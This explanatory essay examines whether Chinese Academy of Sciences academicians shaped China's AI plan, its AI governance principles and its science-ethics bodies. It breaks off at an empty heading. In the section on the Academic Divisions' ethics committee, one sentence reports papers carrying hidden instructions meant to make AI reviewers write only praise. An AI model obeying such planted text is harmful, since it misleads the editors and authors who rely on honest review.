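# The advice of Chinese Academy of Sciences academicians and China's policy on AI and science ethics

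## Who are the CAS academicians, and how does their advice reach the government?

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) is a state body that runs research institutes across China and has an elected membership of leading scientists, called academicians. Together they form the Academic Divisions, which the state defines as its highest advisory body on science and technology. They send the country's leaders studies and recommendations on subjects from lithium supplies to AIDS. Between 2017 and 2023, China adopted a national plan for artificial intelligence (AI), a set of principles for governing AI and several measures on research ethics. "Academicians" often get some of the credit for these policies, but whether they deserve it depends on who gave the advice and whether the decisions show its influence.

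### Academicians, the academy and the engineers

The Academic Divisions of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASAD) began work on 1 June 1955 with 233 members, according to CASAD's *History* (2024). Members hold the title of academician for life and elect new members every two years, according to CASAD's Chinese site. China Daily (2015) reported 724 members in June 2015.

At first the members did much more than advise. They supervised the academy's institutes, and in 1956 they led the drafting of a twelve-year national science plan, for which more than 600 scientists gathered in Beijing. Wang Yangzong (2025) traces how their role changed after that in *试谈中国科学院学部的初心使命及其历史贡献*, a history of the Academic Divisions. The members had to stop work for more than ten years and resumed in 1979. A 1981 charter made the assembly of all members the highest decision-making body of CAS. The assembly elected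 a presidium of 29, which chose the academy's president.

That arrangement lasted just over two years. The heads of the State Council, China's cabinet, wanted the academy to serve economic growth, and two groups of official investigators recommended a change. In January 1984 Fang Yi announced on behalf of the central leadership that the assembly would become the state's highest advisory body on science and technology, and that membership would be an honorary title. The word "academician" replaced "member of the Academic Divisions" only in 1994. Wang Yangzong, who teaches at CAS's university, plainly regards it as a loss that the Academic Divisions ended up without a direct link to the academy's headquarters or its institutes.

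The academicians no longer run CAS, and CAS as an institution does not speak for them. It has a president, a Party leadership group and tens of thousands of employees, most of whom will never be academicians. It also has its own research ethics committee, separate from that of the Academic Divisions, which appears in *中国科学院召开2025年度科研诚信建设与科技伦理治理工作会议*, a CAS notice of its 2025 meeting on integrity and ethics. Many of the institution's public statements are about carrying out policy. In the interview published as China Daily's *Talent cultivation key to self-reliance in sci-tech* (2025), CAS president Hou Jianguo discussed how CAS would implement the Party's recommendations for the next five-year plan. Likewise, the presence of a CAS researcher on a government committee does not show that the academicians advised it.

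The Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE) is a separate organisation from CAS. Six members of the Academic Divisions petitioned for it in April 1992, and it opened in June 1994. Some people hold both titles because 30 CAS academicians were among its first members. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2023) describes itself as a ministry-level institution directly under the State Council. It pays for its advisory studies from its own allocation in the central budget and manages them through its own committees, under its rules for academicians' advisory work, the *中国工程院院士科技咨询工作管理规定* (2025). A newspaper report that credits a policy to "academicians" may be referring to either body, and their advisory work is documented separately.

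### From commission to publication

The Academic Divisions started their first advisory projects in 1986 and set up a standing advisory committee in 1995. The committee's current chairman, the structural biologist Rao Zihe, told the Editorial Board of the Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences in *饶子和：建设战略人才力量 传承“求真”科学精神* (2025) that the presidium and the advisory committee plan the programme as a whole. Below them, the standing committee of each division (such as mathematics and physics, or life sciences and medicine) picks topics, organises the work and vets the reports, while a CAS strategy institute provides research support. According to CASAD's *Consultation and Evaluation*, the academicians propose some topics themselves, and government bodies commission others from them.

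Wang and Liu (2006), two officials in CAS's office for academicians, describe a series of studies on AIDS in unusual detail in *以艾滋病防治咨询研究为例 分析中科院学部咨询研究的科学思想库功能*. The division of life sciences and medicine organised a task force under the academician Zeng Yi, a virologist and epidemiologist (not the AI researcher of the same name). The group travelled to remote and badly affected areas, talked to people at high risk of infection and compared what other countries had tried. It met resistance from some people who feared that a frank account of the epidemic would damage China's image, and from others who thought that handing out condoms and clean needles meant tolerating vice. After several rounds of revision, the division submitted a report to the State Council in 2000 and another in 2004. The *Recommendation for Establishing a National Bioethics Commission* (2017) also came from a commissioned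 study by a task force under an academician.

Wang and Liu, who had good reason to praise the system, complained that academicians usually handled everything from the choice of topic to the final draft with too few research staff, so the quality of a report varied with one academician's time, knowledge and interests.

Advisers hope a leader will respond to their report with a written comment (*pishi*), which often tells subordinates what to do about it. For 2012, the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2014) counted 28 finished pieces of advice and over 40 "important comments" from national leaders. 中国工程科技发展战略广东研究院 (2025), an institute in Guangdong province that organises advisory work by CAE academicians, offers one to two million yuan for a major project and in return requires at least one approving comment from a national, ministerial or provincial leader. This is a CAE rule, and CAS may not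 have an equivalent. Still, an adviser who needs a leader's approval has a reason to recommend what the leader already favours. At a forum that He Tao covered for the news site SciDev.Net, Zhang Laiwu, a vice-minister of science and technology, conceded that reports had to suit policymakers' tastes or risk being ignored.

Wang Yangzong puts the output at nearly 400 reports and recommendations in about ten years, or some 40 a year. For a long time the public saw almost none of them. Lu Yongxiang, then president of the academy, argued at the same forum that CAS should publish every report that contained no state secrets, partly because public pressure would encourage officials to act on them.

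Since 2009 the Academic Divisions have published collections of reports. The latest, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *中国科学院院士咨询建议·第二十辑* (2026), contains 29 texts. One, written five years earlier, in 2021, by a group under the academician Li Qihu, recommends more state support for language technology as a part of AI. Another deals with education in research integrity and ethics. The printed texts are only a few pages each and omit the leaders' comments. The collections exclude secret reports and any others the editors did not select, so a report that is missing from them may still exist.

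### The Academic Divisions' ethics committee

The presidium of the Academic Divisions created the Scientific Ethical Construction Committee in November 1996. The committee at first focused on the behaviour of the academicians themselves. To regulate this, the Academic Divisions adopted a code of self-discipline in 2001, a procedure for dealing with violations in 2004 and a fuller code of conduct in 2014. CASAD's *Enforcement of Scientific Ethics* still puts codes and investigations ahead of research on the ethics of science and technology.

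The committee's research work has nevertheless grown. Its chairman, Hu Haiyan, a specialist in mechanics, told the Editorial Board of the Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences in *胡海岩：加强科技伦理治理 遴选培养优秀人才* (2025) that the committee funds several ethics studies and holds one symposium every year. The symposium began in 2011, and in 2024 the committee opened it to foreign scholars, more than ten of whom attended. The September 2025 meeting dealt with research integrity in the age of AI and drew over 70 participants, according to CASAD's *Symposium on Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). Hu warned there that tools for detecting machine-written text lag behind the tools for producing it. The academician Mei Hong described papers with hidden instructions meant to make AI reviewers write only praise, and called for ethics teaching and a governance system suited to AI.

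A committee like this could plausibly contribute ideas to national policy, since its studies and meetings bring academicians together with the country's ethics scholars. But Hu spoke of policy proposals mainly as something the committee should produce in future, and described its current agenda as carrying out a national policy on ethics governance that the leadership issued in 2022. Nothing the committee has said since then can have shaped that policy. Showing that its earlier advice did would require a specific study or recommendation dated before the policy was issued.

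### The 863 letter and four grades of evidence

The best-documented case of academicians' influence is a letter that four members of the Academic Divisions sent on 3 March 1986 to Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader. Wang Daheng, an optics specialist, drafted it, and three colleagues signed with him: the nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang, the radio engineer Chen Fangyun and Yang Jiachi, an expert on spacecraft control. The United States had announced its "Star Wars" missile defence programme and Europe its Eureka research programme, and the four urged China to keep up with strategic high technology abroad. Liu (2019) recounts in *863计划* that Deng wrote his comment two days later, saying that the matter needed a quick decision and allowed no delay.

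More than 200 experts worked on the idea for the next half-year, Kankanews reports, and on 18 November 1986 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council circulated the outline of a national high-technology programme. The programme was named 863 after the year and month of the letter. The outline covered seven fields and listed biotechnology first, which surprised even biologists. When officials asked the physicist Wang Ganchang about money, he hesitated and suggested 200 million yuan a year. The leadership approved 10 billion, according to Xinmin Weekly (2019). Spread over the roughly 15 years the work was expected to take, that was more than three times the annual amount he had suggested.

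The letter therefore explains why the programme exists much better than it explains the programme's contents or size, which others worked out afterwards. It was also a personal appeal to one leader, made outside the system of commissioned studies, which was only starting that year. Later accounts differ on who deserves credit. China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)* credits the four scientists by name and Deng's personal approval, whereas the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Reform and Opening-up* (2022) credits "CAS proposals", presenting a letter from four members as an achievement of the institution.

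Four kinds of evidence come together in this case, and they differ in strength. From weakest to strongest:

1. **Participation.** An academician took part in making the measure, for instance as a member of a drafting group.
2. **Timing.** The advice came before the decision.
3. **Matching text.** The adopted measure contains what the advice recommended.
4. **Acknowledgement.** Officials with a part in the decision said that the advice had moved them.

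Participation proves little by itself, because Chinese institutions often invite academicians to sit on or chair panels to make the result look legitimate and scientific, as Wang Yangzong observes. Timing rules out comments made after the event, but several groups may have been recommending the same thing at once. A match between advice and policy is stronger evidence when the advice was specific or unpopular than when it repeated what ministries already wanted. Acknowledgement is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence, though polite praise for "the contribution of scientists" shows little. Deng's comment is strong evidence because it answered a particular letter and ordered action on it.

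The AIDS reports reach the third grade. In 2000 the task force recommended a leading group under the premier or a vice-premier, and in 2004 the State Council formed an AIDS committee under Vice-Premier Wu Yi. The task force also recommended trials of methadone treatment for drug users, which the health ministry began to organise in 2003. Some of the advice conflicted with the laws of the time, so the match with later policy goes beyond commonplace recommendations. Wang and Liu admitted that they could not tell how far the government had adopted the reports' recommendations, but they still claimed that the reports had an important influence. Comparing dates and texts cannot establish this, because the epidemic was spreading and other people were also advising the government.

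### The five measures

- **July 2017:** the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan).
- **June 2019:** a national expert committee on AI governance, created under the office that promotes the 2017 plan, published the Governance Principles for the New Generation of AI (the 2019 principles).
- **July 2019:** the Party's Central Commission for Comprehensively Deepening Reform approved the creation of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee (the National Ethics Committee).
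- **March 2022:** the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the Opinions on Strengthening Science and Technology Ethics Governance (the 2022 Opinions).
- **September 2023:** ten bodies, headed by the Ministry of Science and Technology, issued the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial) (the 2023 review measures).

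## Did CAS academicians shape the 2017 AI plan and the 2019 governance principles?

The State Council released the 2017 plan on 20 July 2017. At a briefing the next day, vice-minister of science Li Meng said that Xu Kuangdi and a group of other academicians had proposed in July 2016 that China start a major AI research programme. The central leadership quickly accepted the proposal and ordered both a national plan and a research project. The science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planning agency), CAE and others that Li did not name then drafted the plan under Vice-Premier Liu Yandong. This account comes from the State Council information office's transcript of the briefing (国务院新闻办, 2017).

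Xu is a former president of CAE. Li did not say which academy the other petitioners belonged to, so some may have been CAS academicians. Li did not name CAS as a drafter, and mentioned it only when describing the several hundred experts who had worked on the plan and the studies behind it. These experts included academicians of both academies, university researchers and company specialists. He mentioned CAE a second time, for organising the early research that the drafters built on.

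CAE therefore has the strongest of the four grades of evidence, an official acknowledgement, from a ministry that helped write the plan. CAS academicians have only the weakest, participation, and Li gave no names. Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* reports that many of the scientists from 12 institutions who wrote a 2020 survey of Chinese AI had also taken part in stages of the plan. But Synced, a technology news site, did not report which academies, if any, they belonged to or what they contributed.

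### From AI 2.0 to the plan

CAE's early research was a consulting project called AI 2.0, led by the computer scientist and CAE academician Pan Yunhe. At the end of 2016, Pan argued in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016) that AI's past setbacks occurred because it was out of step with the information environment of the time. One of his examples was Japan's attempt to build an intelligent computer, which cost 850 million dollars and produced no breakthrough. The internet, sensors and big data had since transformed that environment, and he recommended five lines of research for China. The same five are listed first among the basic theories in the 2017 plan, which a group of China specialists translated into English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

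| Pan's paper | 2017 plan | What the research is about |
|---|---|---|
| Big-data-based intelligence | Big data intelligence | Turning data into knowledge, and knowledge into decisions |
| Internet crowd intelligence | Swarm intelligence | Getting large numbers of people and machines to solve problems together online |
| Cross-media intelligence | Cross-media sensing and computing | Combining text, images, sound and video |
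| Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence | Hybrid and enhanced intelligence | Joint work by people and machines, for example through wearable devices |
| Autonomous-intelligence systems | Autonomous coordination and control, and optimized decision-making | Driverless vehicles, other unmanned machines and smart factories |

"Crowd" and "swarm" are two translations of the same Chinese term. The drafters added three more fields to Pan's five: advanced machine learning, computing modelled on the brain, and quantum computing for AI.

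Some items on the list are more distinctive than big data and driverless cars, which almost any AI strategy of 2017 would have included. Pan credited the concept of "cross-media computing" to Chinese scientists and cited a 2008 paper he had co-written. One of his examples of crowd intelligence was EyeWire, an online game in which 165,000 volunteers helped map nerve cells in the retina. Two groups working independently would be unlikely to choose the same five items.

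Li's briefing supports the same conclusion. When a state television reporter asked what was new about "new-generation" AI, Li described the same five shifts that Pan had described, in the same order, including one from humanlike robots to autonomous systems of every kind. He added, in nearly the same words as a sentence in Pan's paper, that AI could read, manage and recombine human knowledge and make suggestions about production, daily life, resources and the environment.

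The paper cannot have prompted the proposal, which came five months earlier, but it shows what Pan was thinking while the plan was taking shape. Since CAE was one of the drafters, people from the AI 2.0 project may have written the passages that resemble the paper. In that case, they helped write the plan as well as advising on it.

Xi Jinping may also have written a comment in response to the 2016 proposal, as Deng did to the 863 letter. Li told reporters that Xi had commented on AI several times, and paraphrased him as writing that AI would profoundly change human life and the world. The CAS academician Tan Tieniu dated almost the same words to July 2016, the month of the proposal, in a lecture that DigiChina translated as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018). Neither Li nor Tan said that Xi was replying to the academicians, so the connection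 is only an inference.

Pan's five directions were still in use in 2020, well after the drafting. The research project that the leadership had ordered was added as the sixteenth in a series of major national projects originally planned as fifteen. The project's 2020 call for applications, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, gives the five directions as its overall framework.

### Ethics, law and safety in the 2017 plan

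The State Council set targets for AI governance in three steps. By 2020, China was to have its first ethical norms and regulations for some areas of AI. By 2025, it was to have the beginnings of a system of laws, norms and policies, and be able to assess and control AI safety (*anquan*, which also means security). By 2030, the system was to be more complete.

To get there, the drafters wanted research on civil and criminal liability for harm caused by AI applications, and on the protection of privacy and property. They also planned a system for tracing responsibility, a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and an ethical framework for collaboration between humans and machines. Safety rules would come first for driverless vehicles and service robots, which were closest to practical use. Regulators would supervise AI from the design of an algorithm to its use, holding designers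 accountable and monitoring how others applied the technology. The drafters expected employment to be the main concern in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

These were substantial commitments for 2017, but they appear among the supporting measures at the end of the plan, under a heading about norms that "promote the development of AI".

Hardly any of this is in Pan's paper. He mentioned warnings that AI could end the human race, but only when describing the excitement after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He thought machines were unlikely to surpass humans in general intelligence in the next 60 years. The closest he came to a governance proposal was suggesting that scientists and think tanks from different countries work together on the "appropriate development" of AI.

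CAE's project and the ministries may have dealt with ethics elsewhere. Li credited nobody in particular with these parts of the plan. When a reporter asked about the dispute over a Baidu driverless car on Beijing's Fifth Ring Road, he said that the effects of AI were controllable on the whole and that the government would make specific rules after thorough research.

If CAS academicians influenced any part of the plan, it may well have been the part on ethics, since the Academic Divisions already had their own ethics committee. But Li did not mention that committee.

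### The Strategic Advisory Committee

The plan also provided for a committee to advise on AI strategy. The science ministry announced its 27 members on 15 November 2017, with Pan as head. Ben Murphy, who compiled profiles of them for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counted 16 other academicians from the two academies, three researchers, two professors and five people from industry. At least three of the 16 belonged to CAS: the computer scientist Mei Hong, the electronic engineer Huang Ru and Xu Zongben, listed as a CAS academician in Shenzhen University's *College Introduction*.

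Seventeen of the committee's 27 members were academicians, but the ministry appointed them four months after the State Council had issued the plan. Their membership shows whom the government wanted to consult while carrying out the plan. Pan also helped draft it, but membership isn't evidence that the others did.

There is also little public evidence of what the committee did. Apart from the founding meeting, Murphy found press reports of only one event that all its members attended, a February 2019 meeting of the plan's Promotion Office, which brings together 15 ministries and commissions. One member, Min Wanli from industry, told a business newspaper that the committee's task was to give the government professional, strategic guidance, particularly on developing the AI industry.

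### Tan Tieniu's lecture

Tan Tieniu's advice on AI law and ethics is easier to identify because the full text of his lecture is public. Tan, a computer vision specialist who was then deputy secretary-general of CAS, spoke to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, in the autumn of 2018. Most of the lecture was about the technology, the industry and China's position relative to the United States. He warned that investment in AI was at risk of overheating and that the public expected too much of the technology.

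The last two of Tan's eight recommendations dealt with law and society. He told the legislators that China was behind in regulating AI and managing its risks, and that this could hold back the technology. He recommended more research on legislation, new laws and a "robust, open, and transparent AI supervision system". He also wanted systematic studies of how AI would affect national security, jobs, ethics and privacy, and a better channel of communication between scientists and ethicists. Earlier in the lecture he had raised several unsettled questions, including whether an AI system could be a legal person, who owns what it creates and how to deal with bias.

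The lecture shows that a CAS academician had access to senior lawmakers, but not that he changed anything they did. Much of his advice was already policy. The State Council had promised an "open and transparent AI supervision system" in the 2017 plan, and Tan presented the plan as something to carry out. If a later measure resembles the lecture, both may have followed the plan. The lecture is also of little use for tracing influence on the five measures, because none of them is a law that the legislature passed. The published text gives Tan's administrative post at CAS and not his title of academician, so he may have been speaking for the institution as much as for its elected members.

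For the 2019 principles, the lecture therefore reaches only the second grade of evidence, timing, since it came some eight months before them.

### The 2019 principles and their authors

The Promotion Office created the AI governance committee to study the legal, ethical and social questions that AI raises and to promote international governance. Writing the principles was the committee's main task for 2019. It first collected suggestions online, then held repeated expert discussions and consulted various parties, according to the announcement of 17 June 2019. There are eight principles, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation also posted in English:

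1. Harmony and human-friendliness: AI should serve human well-being, respect human values and rights, and not be open to misuse.
2. Fairness and justice: developers should remove prejudice and discrimination as far as possible from data, algorithms and products.
3. Inclusion and sharing: AI should help to protect the environment, narrow regional gaps and support vulnerable groups, without monopolies over data and platforms.
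4. Respect for privacy: people should have the right to know about and choose how others use their personal information, and to withdraw permission.
5. Safety and controllability: AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and easier to audit.
6. Shared responsibility: developers, users and others should each have clear responsibilities, and people should learn of the risks in advance.
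7. Openness and collaboration: disciplines, organisations and countries should work together towards an international framework.
8. Agile governance: regulators should find and resolve problems quickly, and research should continue into the risks of more advanced AI.

The committee signed the principles collectively, and the announcement does not list the members. The committee's chair is Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University. Xue already had other ways to advise the government. He was one of the two professors on the Strategic Advisory Committee, and his profile at Tsinghua's Schwarzman College lists him as a counsellor to the State Council.

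Zeng Yi has been a member since 2019, according to *Advisory and Working Groups*, a page on the website of his research project, BrainCog. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* describes him as a professor at the CAS Institute of Automation. He works for CAS but is not one of its academicians. The institute posted the principles in English, but the post links to China Daily, so the post does not show that CAS wrote them.

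Neither of the two known members is a CAS academician, though some of the other members may have been. There is therefore no proof that any CAS academician worked on the principles. Academicians on the Strategic Advisory Committee could have commented, since that committee attended the Promotion Office's meeting four months before the principles came out, but it is not known whether Mei Hong or anyone else did.

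The wording of the principles seems to come mainly from the 2017 plan. The fifth principle includes developing the capacity to assess and control AI safety, which was the plan's target for 2025. In the preamble, the committee characterised the new stage of AI by human-machine coordination and collective intelligence, two of the features listed in the plan's opening pages. Both resemble directions in Pan's paper. If any academician's ideas influenced the principles, they were most likely those of Pan, a member of CAE, and they concern the nature of AI rather than its governance.

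Fairness is a possible exception. The plan's sections on ethics and supervision do not deal with bias, while Tan had raised discrimination and bias with the legislators in 2018. But he had listed them as familiar problems, and the committee could have picked them up from many other people. The call for research on more advanced AI fits Tan less well, since he had called the idea that robots would rule the world within 30 years a misconception. The call is closer to the interests of Zeng, who directs a Center for Long-term AI, but attributing it to Zeng on that basis is a guess.

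In September 2021 the same committee published the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, which cover the management, development, supply and use of AI in more detail. No CAS academician is known to have served on the committee, so the norms don't strengthen the case that academicians influenced the 2019 principles.

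## Did academicians' advice lead to the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee?

The National Ethics Committee has a closer precedent in CAS academicians' advice than the 2017 plan or the 2019 principles do. About two years before the Party leadership approved the committee, a group led by the biochemist and CAS academician Lin Qishui recommended a national bioethics commission under the State Council. The Academic Divisions had commissioned the group's study, so the recommendation came through their official advisory channel.

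### Lin Qishui's recommendation

China had been building a system of ethics committees since the 1990s. Hospitals, universities and research institutes ran the committees that reviewed projects, while those of ministries and regional governments mostly gave policy advice. In the *Recommendation for Establishing a National Bioethics Commission*, Lin's group complained that many reviews were a formality. Some researchers asked for a review only after finishing their experiments, when they were about to publish. Foreign researchers running drug trials at several sites could look for another Chinese partner if one partner's committee turned them down. A single committee might also have to answer to three regulators with overlapping duties.

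Nobody supervised the committees, which were left to work "in good conscience", as the group put it. No higher body could settle disputes between them, whereas the United States, Britain and Sweden all had agencies for this purpose. China also had no national law on ethics review, only rules that government departments had written for their own fields.

The group blamed these problems mainly on the lack of a national commission, and proposed one that would report directly to the State Council. It would have sub-commissions for fields such as genetic resources, laboratory animals, clinical research, stem cells, nanotechnology, synthetic biology and food safety, and could set up temporary task forces. The group did not list AI among these fields. The commission's members would serve five-year terms and would include life scientists, doctors, lawyers, psychologists, policy researchers, administrators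 and representatives of social organisations. The commission would promote legislation, write general principles for ethics committees at every level, and head a hierarchy in which higher committees supervised lower ones.

This text appeared in English in issue 3 of 2017 of the academy's bulletin, and a library record confirms the year, issue and page numbers. But the copy on the bulletin's website is dated 1 March 2019, three months after the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, so a reader who finds only that copy could easily mistake the recommendation for a response to the scandal. The wording also fits the 2017 date. The group did not mention He Jiankui, and it listed the National Health and Family Planning Commission, which the government abolished in March 2018, as a current regulator.

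It is less clear what happened to the recommendation inside the government. The published version does not include the date the group submitted its report or any comment from a leader.

### The He Jiankui affair

He Jiankui announced on 26 November 2018 that he had used CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene in human embryos. He wanted to make the children immune to HIV. Twin girls had already been born. Hundreds of Chinese scientists condemned the experiment and questioned whether it was safe or effective.

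Zhang (2019) reported in the China Daily article *Ethics reviews need upgrade, experts say* that officials reacted quickly. In December the National Natural Science Foundation, the main funder of basic research, told the institutes it supports to guard better against ethical and security risks in fields such as biotechnology and information technology. It threatened to cut off serious offenders for three to five years. In late January the science and finance ministries urged research institutes to set up ethics oversight committees. Premier Li Keqiang also spoke out against unethical research.

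Xinhua reported that Xi Jinping chaired the ninth meeting of the Party's Central Commission for Comprehensively Deepening Reform on 24 July 2019. The commission approved a plan for the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. China Daily's *国家科技伦理委员会* (2019) says the committee was to promote a more comprehensive, orderly and coordinated system of governance. *China approves ethics advisory group after CRISPR-babies scandal* (Jia, 2019) notes that the decision came less than a year after He Jiankui's announcement. Four weeks after the meeting, the government had still not released any details about what the committee would do, according to *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech* (Wang, 2019).

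### Comparing the recommendation with the committee

| | Lin's group, 2017 | National Ethics Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Life sciences and medicine, with some neighbouring fields | All of science and technology, including AI |
| Place in government | Under the State Council, reporting directly to it | A coordinating body of the State Council until March 2023, then an expert committee under a Party commission |
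| Sub-committees | One for each of several fields, with temporary task forces | At least two, for medical ethics and AI ethics |
| Powers | Promote laws, write general principles, supervise lower committees | Coordinated policy and approved draft rules until 2023; since then has drafted guidelines |
| Members | Scientists, doctors, lawyers, psychologists, officials and others, for five years | No full public list |

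The two bodies were most alike in their place in government and their division into sub-committees. Neither similarity is strong evidence that the advice led to the committee. A body meant to coordinate several ministries has to rank above them, and in China's government that usually means the State Council or the Party leadership. Sub-committees are an obvious way to organise any committee that deals with several fields.

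Lin's group wanted a bioethics commission, and even nanotechnology and food safety were on its list because of their connection with living things. The leadership created a much broader committee, covering science and technology as a whole. It may have expanded Lin's idea or started from a different one. Officials had their own reasons for wanting a broader committee. The science foundation had already dealt with information technology and biotechnology together in December 2018, and the AI governance committee had published the 2019 principles a month before the July meeting.

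Supervision was central to Lin's proposal, and here the match is poor. The 2022 Opinions, which also set out the National Ethics Committee's role, give universities, laboratories and other institutions the main responsibility for reviews and give the science ministry overall oversight, according to the summary in *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

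The government dealt with several of the group's complaints in February 2023, when four ministries and agencies issued rules for reviewing life science and medical research on humans. Researchers must now upload the ethics committee's opinion to a national database before they start work. Every institution in a multi-site study must arrange a review. Ethics committees must register with the authorities and report to them every year. But health and education officials are the supervisors, and other research institutes answer to their own departments, an arrangement close to the divided system Lin's group had wanted to replace.

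The National Ethics Committee did have one substantial power at that time. It had to approve the February 2023 rules before the State Council agreed to them. Lin's group had recommended a commission that would help make rules, and for a while China had a similar body.

### Other explanations

The He Jiankui affair is the best explanation for the timing. Lin's recommendation had been in print for more than a year when He made his announcement, with no public sign that the leadership intended to act on it. Xi approved the committee eight months after the announcement. BioNews, a British publication on genetics and fertility, also treats the committee as part of China's response to the scandal.

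However, the scandal alone does not explain why the leadership set up a national committee, since it could have settled for harsher punishments or a new law. It may have chosen a committee because people had been recommending one for years, but Lin's group was only one of many doing so.

In April 2002 about 40 life scientists, ethicists, social scientists and lawyers met in Beijing for a Xiangshan Science Conference, one of a series of small expert meetings. Gong Xu, an official at the science foundation, summarised the discussion in *我国生命科学研究中的伦理与法律问题* (2002). The participants urged the government to create national and local bioethics committees as soon as possible. An official attended on behalf of a vice-minister of science and technology, so the ministry had heard the idea 15 years before Lin's group published it.

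They worried about China's scientists as well as its patients. Zhu Zuoyan, an academician and biologist who had helped initiate the meeting, complained that the media repeated one-sided Western views and gave the public a mistaken idea of modern biology, which put pressure on researchers and even affected policy. He thought clear rules that society had agreed on would be the best way to remove the public's doubts.

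The ethicist Zhai Xiaomei was another persistent advocate of stronger oversight. In May 2019, two months before the committee's approval, she and three other scholars published an article in *Nature* calling for clearer rules and severe punishments. She was also deputy director of the National Health Commission's expert committee on medical ethics, which gave her a more direct connection to the government than publishing a study would. Zhai told Wang in August that there had "long been calls" for a top-level committee. She blamed gaps in supervision on departments' differing standards, much as Lin's group had. So many people shared this diagnosis that its appearance in official thinking does not show whose advice officials followed.

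These earlier calls weaken the case for Lin's study, but not for academicians as a group. Zhu was a CAS academician, and so was Xu Zhihong, then president of Peking University, who gave one of the main talks at the 2002 meeting. The ethicist Qiu Renzong also spoke there, and Zhai took part in the Academic Divisions' ethics symposium in 2019. Academicians and ethicists had been discussing these questions together for 17 years, and it is probably impossible to tell which of them first persuaded anyone in government.

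At the 2019 symposium, Xu called for a national authority with legal powers and an ethics committee drawn from several ministries. This closely resembles what the leadership approved, but it is unclear whether he spoke before the approval. Guangming Daily reported the symposium on 1 August, a week after the approval, and described the meeting only as recent, so Xu may have been recommending something the leadership had already decided. He later co-wrote a paper on the governance of gene editing, *基因编辑技术伦理治理探讨* (2021), which the Academic Divisions funded.

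Lin's recommendation therefore has the second grade of evidence (timing) and part of the third (matching text), but not the fourth, because no official is known to have acknowledged it. Plausibly, the scandal made the leadership want to act, and years of advice, including Lin's, had made a national committee the obvious thing to create. Without the scandal, the committee would probably have come later or not at all. The leadership could have got the same basic idea from several other people if Lin's study had not existed.

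### Who sits on the committee?

The government does not appear to have published a full list of members. Zeng Yi of the AI governance committee, whom Responsible AI UK lists as a board member, is one known member of the AI ethics sub-committee. According to BioNews, Zhai was a key author of the medical ethics sub-committee's 2024 guidelines on human genome editing, so she presumably belongs to that sub-committee. She is a professor of medical humanities, and neither she nor Zeng is a CAS academician.

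CAS academicians may well be among the other members, but there is no public evidence of it. There is also no sign of a formal link with the Academic Divisions' ethics committee. Its chairman, Hu Haiyan, did not mention the National Ethics Committee in his 2025 interview, even when asked what part his committee should play in the country's ethics governance. If his committee nominated members of the national committee or sent it reports, it would have been natural to say so then.

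### The 2023 change of status

In March 2023 the leadership created a Central Science and Technology Commission to strengthen the Party's control over science policy, and abolished four existing leading groups. The National Ethics Committee remained, but changed from a coordinating body of the State Council to what CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023) calls "an academic and professional expert committee" under the new commission.

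Translations differ on how much authority the committee lost. CSET says it was formerly a "decision-making and coordinating body", while BioNews calls it an "advisory and coordinating organ". The Chinese text of the plan supports BioNews's more modest version, since it uses the word for decision-making to describe the new Party commission but not the ethics committee's former status.

The change still seems to have mattered. The announcement of the February rules on human research included the ethics committee's approval. When ten bodies issued the 2023 review measures in September, their covering notice mentioned only the agreement of the Central Science and Technology Commission, though the ethics committee may have commented on the draft.

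BioNews infers that the government thought the committee had completed its task after the scandal. That is possible, but the plan does not give this reason, and the reorganisation also affected many bodies unrelated to research ethics. The leadership may simply have wanted the Party to make the decisions and the experts to advise it. Either way, the committee lost its place under the State Council, the feature that most resembled the commission Lin had proposed.

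### Guidelines since 2023

The committee's sub-committees have since written guidelines for particular fields. The medical ethics sub-committee's guidelines on human genome editing, issued in July 2024, cover the kind of experiment He carried out. Scientists may edit human embryos in the laboratory under strict conditions, but may not use them to start a pregnancy. They may also run clinical studies that edit a patient's ordinary body cells, if the purpose is to treat or prevent disease. The sub-committee called any clinical research involving changes that future generations would inherit irresponsible, and said it was not permitted at present.

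It would allow scientists to consider such research once they had solved the problems of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed, subject to careful assessment and strict supervision. Zhai said in an interview that the authors wanted to "leave an opening" for future clinical research on inherited changes. BioNews welcomed the support for innovation but worried that the authors had not said who decides what counts as doing good. He Jiankui had also presented his experiment as a way of helping families affected by HIV.

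The sub-committee on AI drafted guidelines for research on brain-computer interfaces, which the science ministry published in February 2024. The more general rules have come from ministries. The industry ministry, the cyberspace administration's office and other bodies drafted a regulation requiring companies, universities and other AI developers to set up an ethics review committee or pay an outside one to conduct the reviews. According to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, China released the final trial version in April 2026.

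## What did academicians contribute to the 2022 Opinions and the 2023 review measures?

The Academic Divisions funded studies of AI ethics and gene editing years before the leadership issued the 2022 Opinions, and two CAS academicians published proposals from those studies. Much of what they proposed is also in the Opinions. But the proposals appeared in print in November 2021, more than three months after the science ministry had released a draft of the Opinions for public comment, and other people had already recommended most of them. There is even less evidence that academicians contributed to the 2023 review measures. CAS and CAE issued the measures jointly with eight other bodies, but no advice from academicians is known to have led to them.

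### The proposals of 2021

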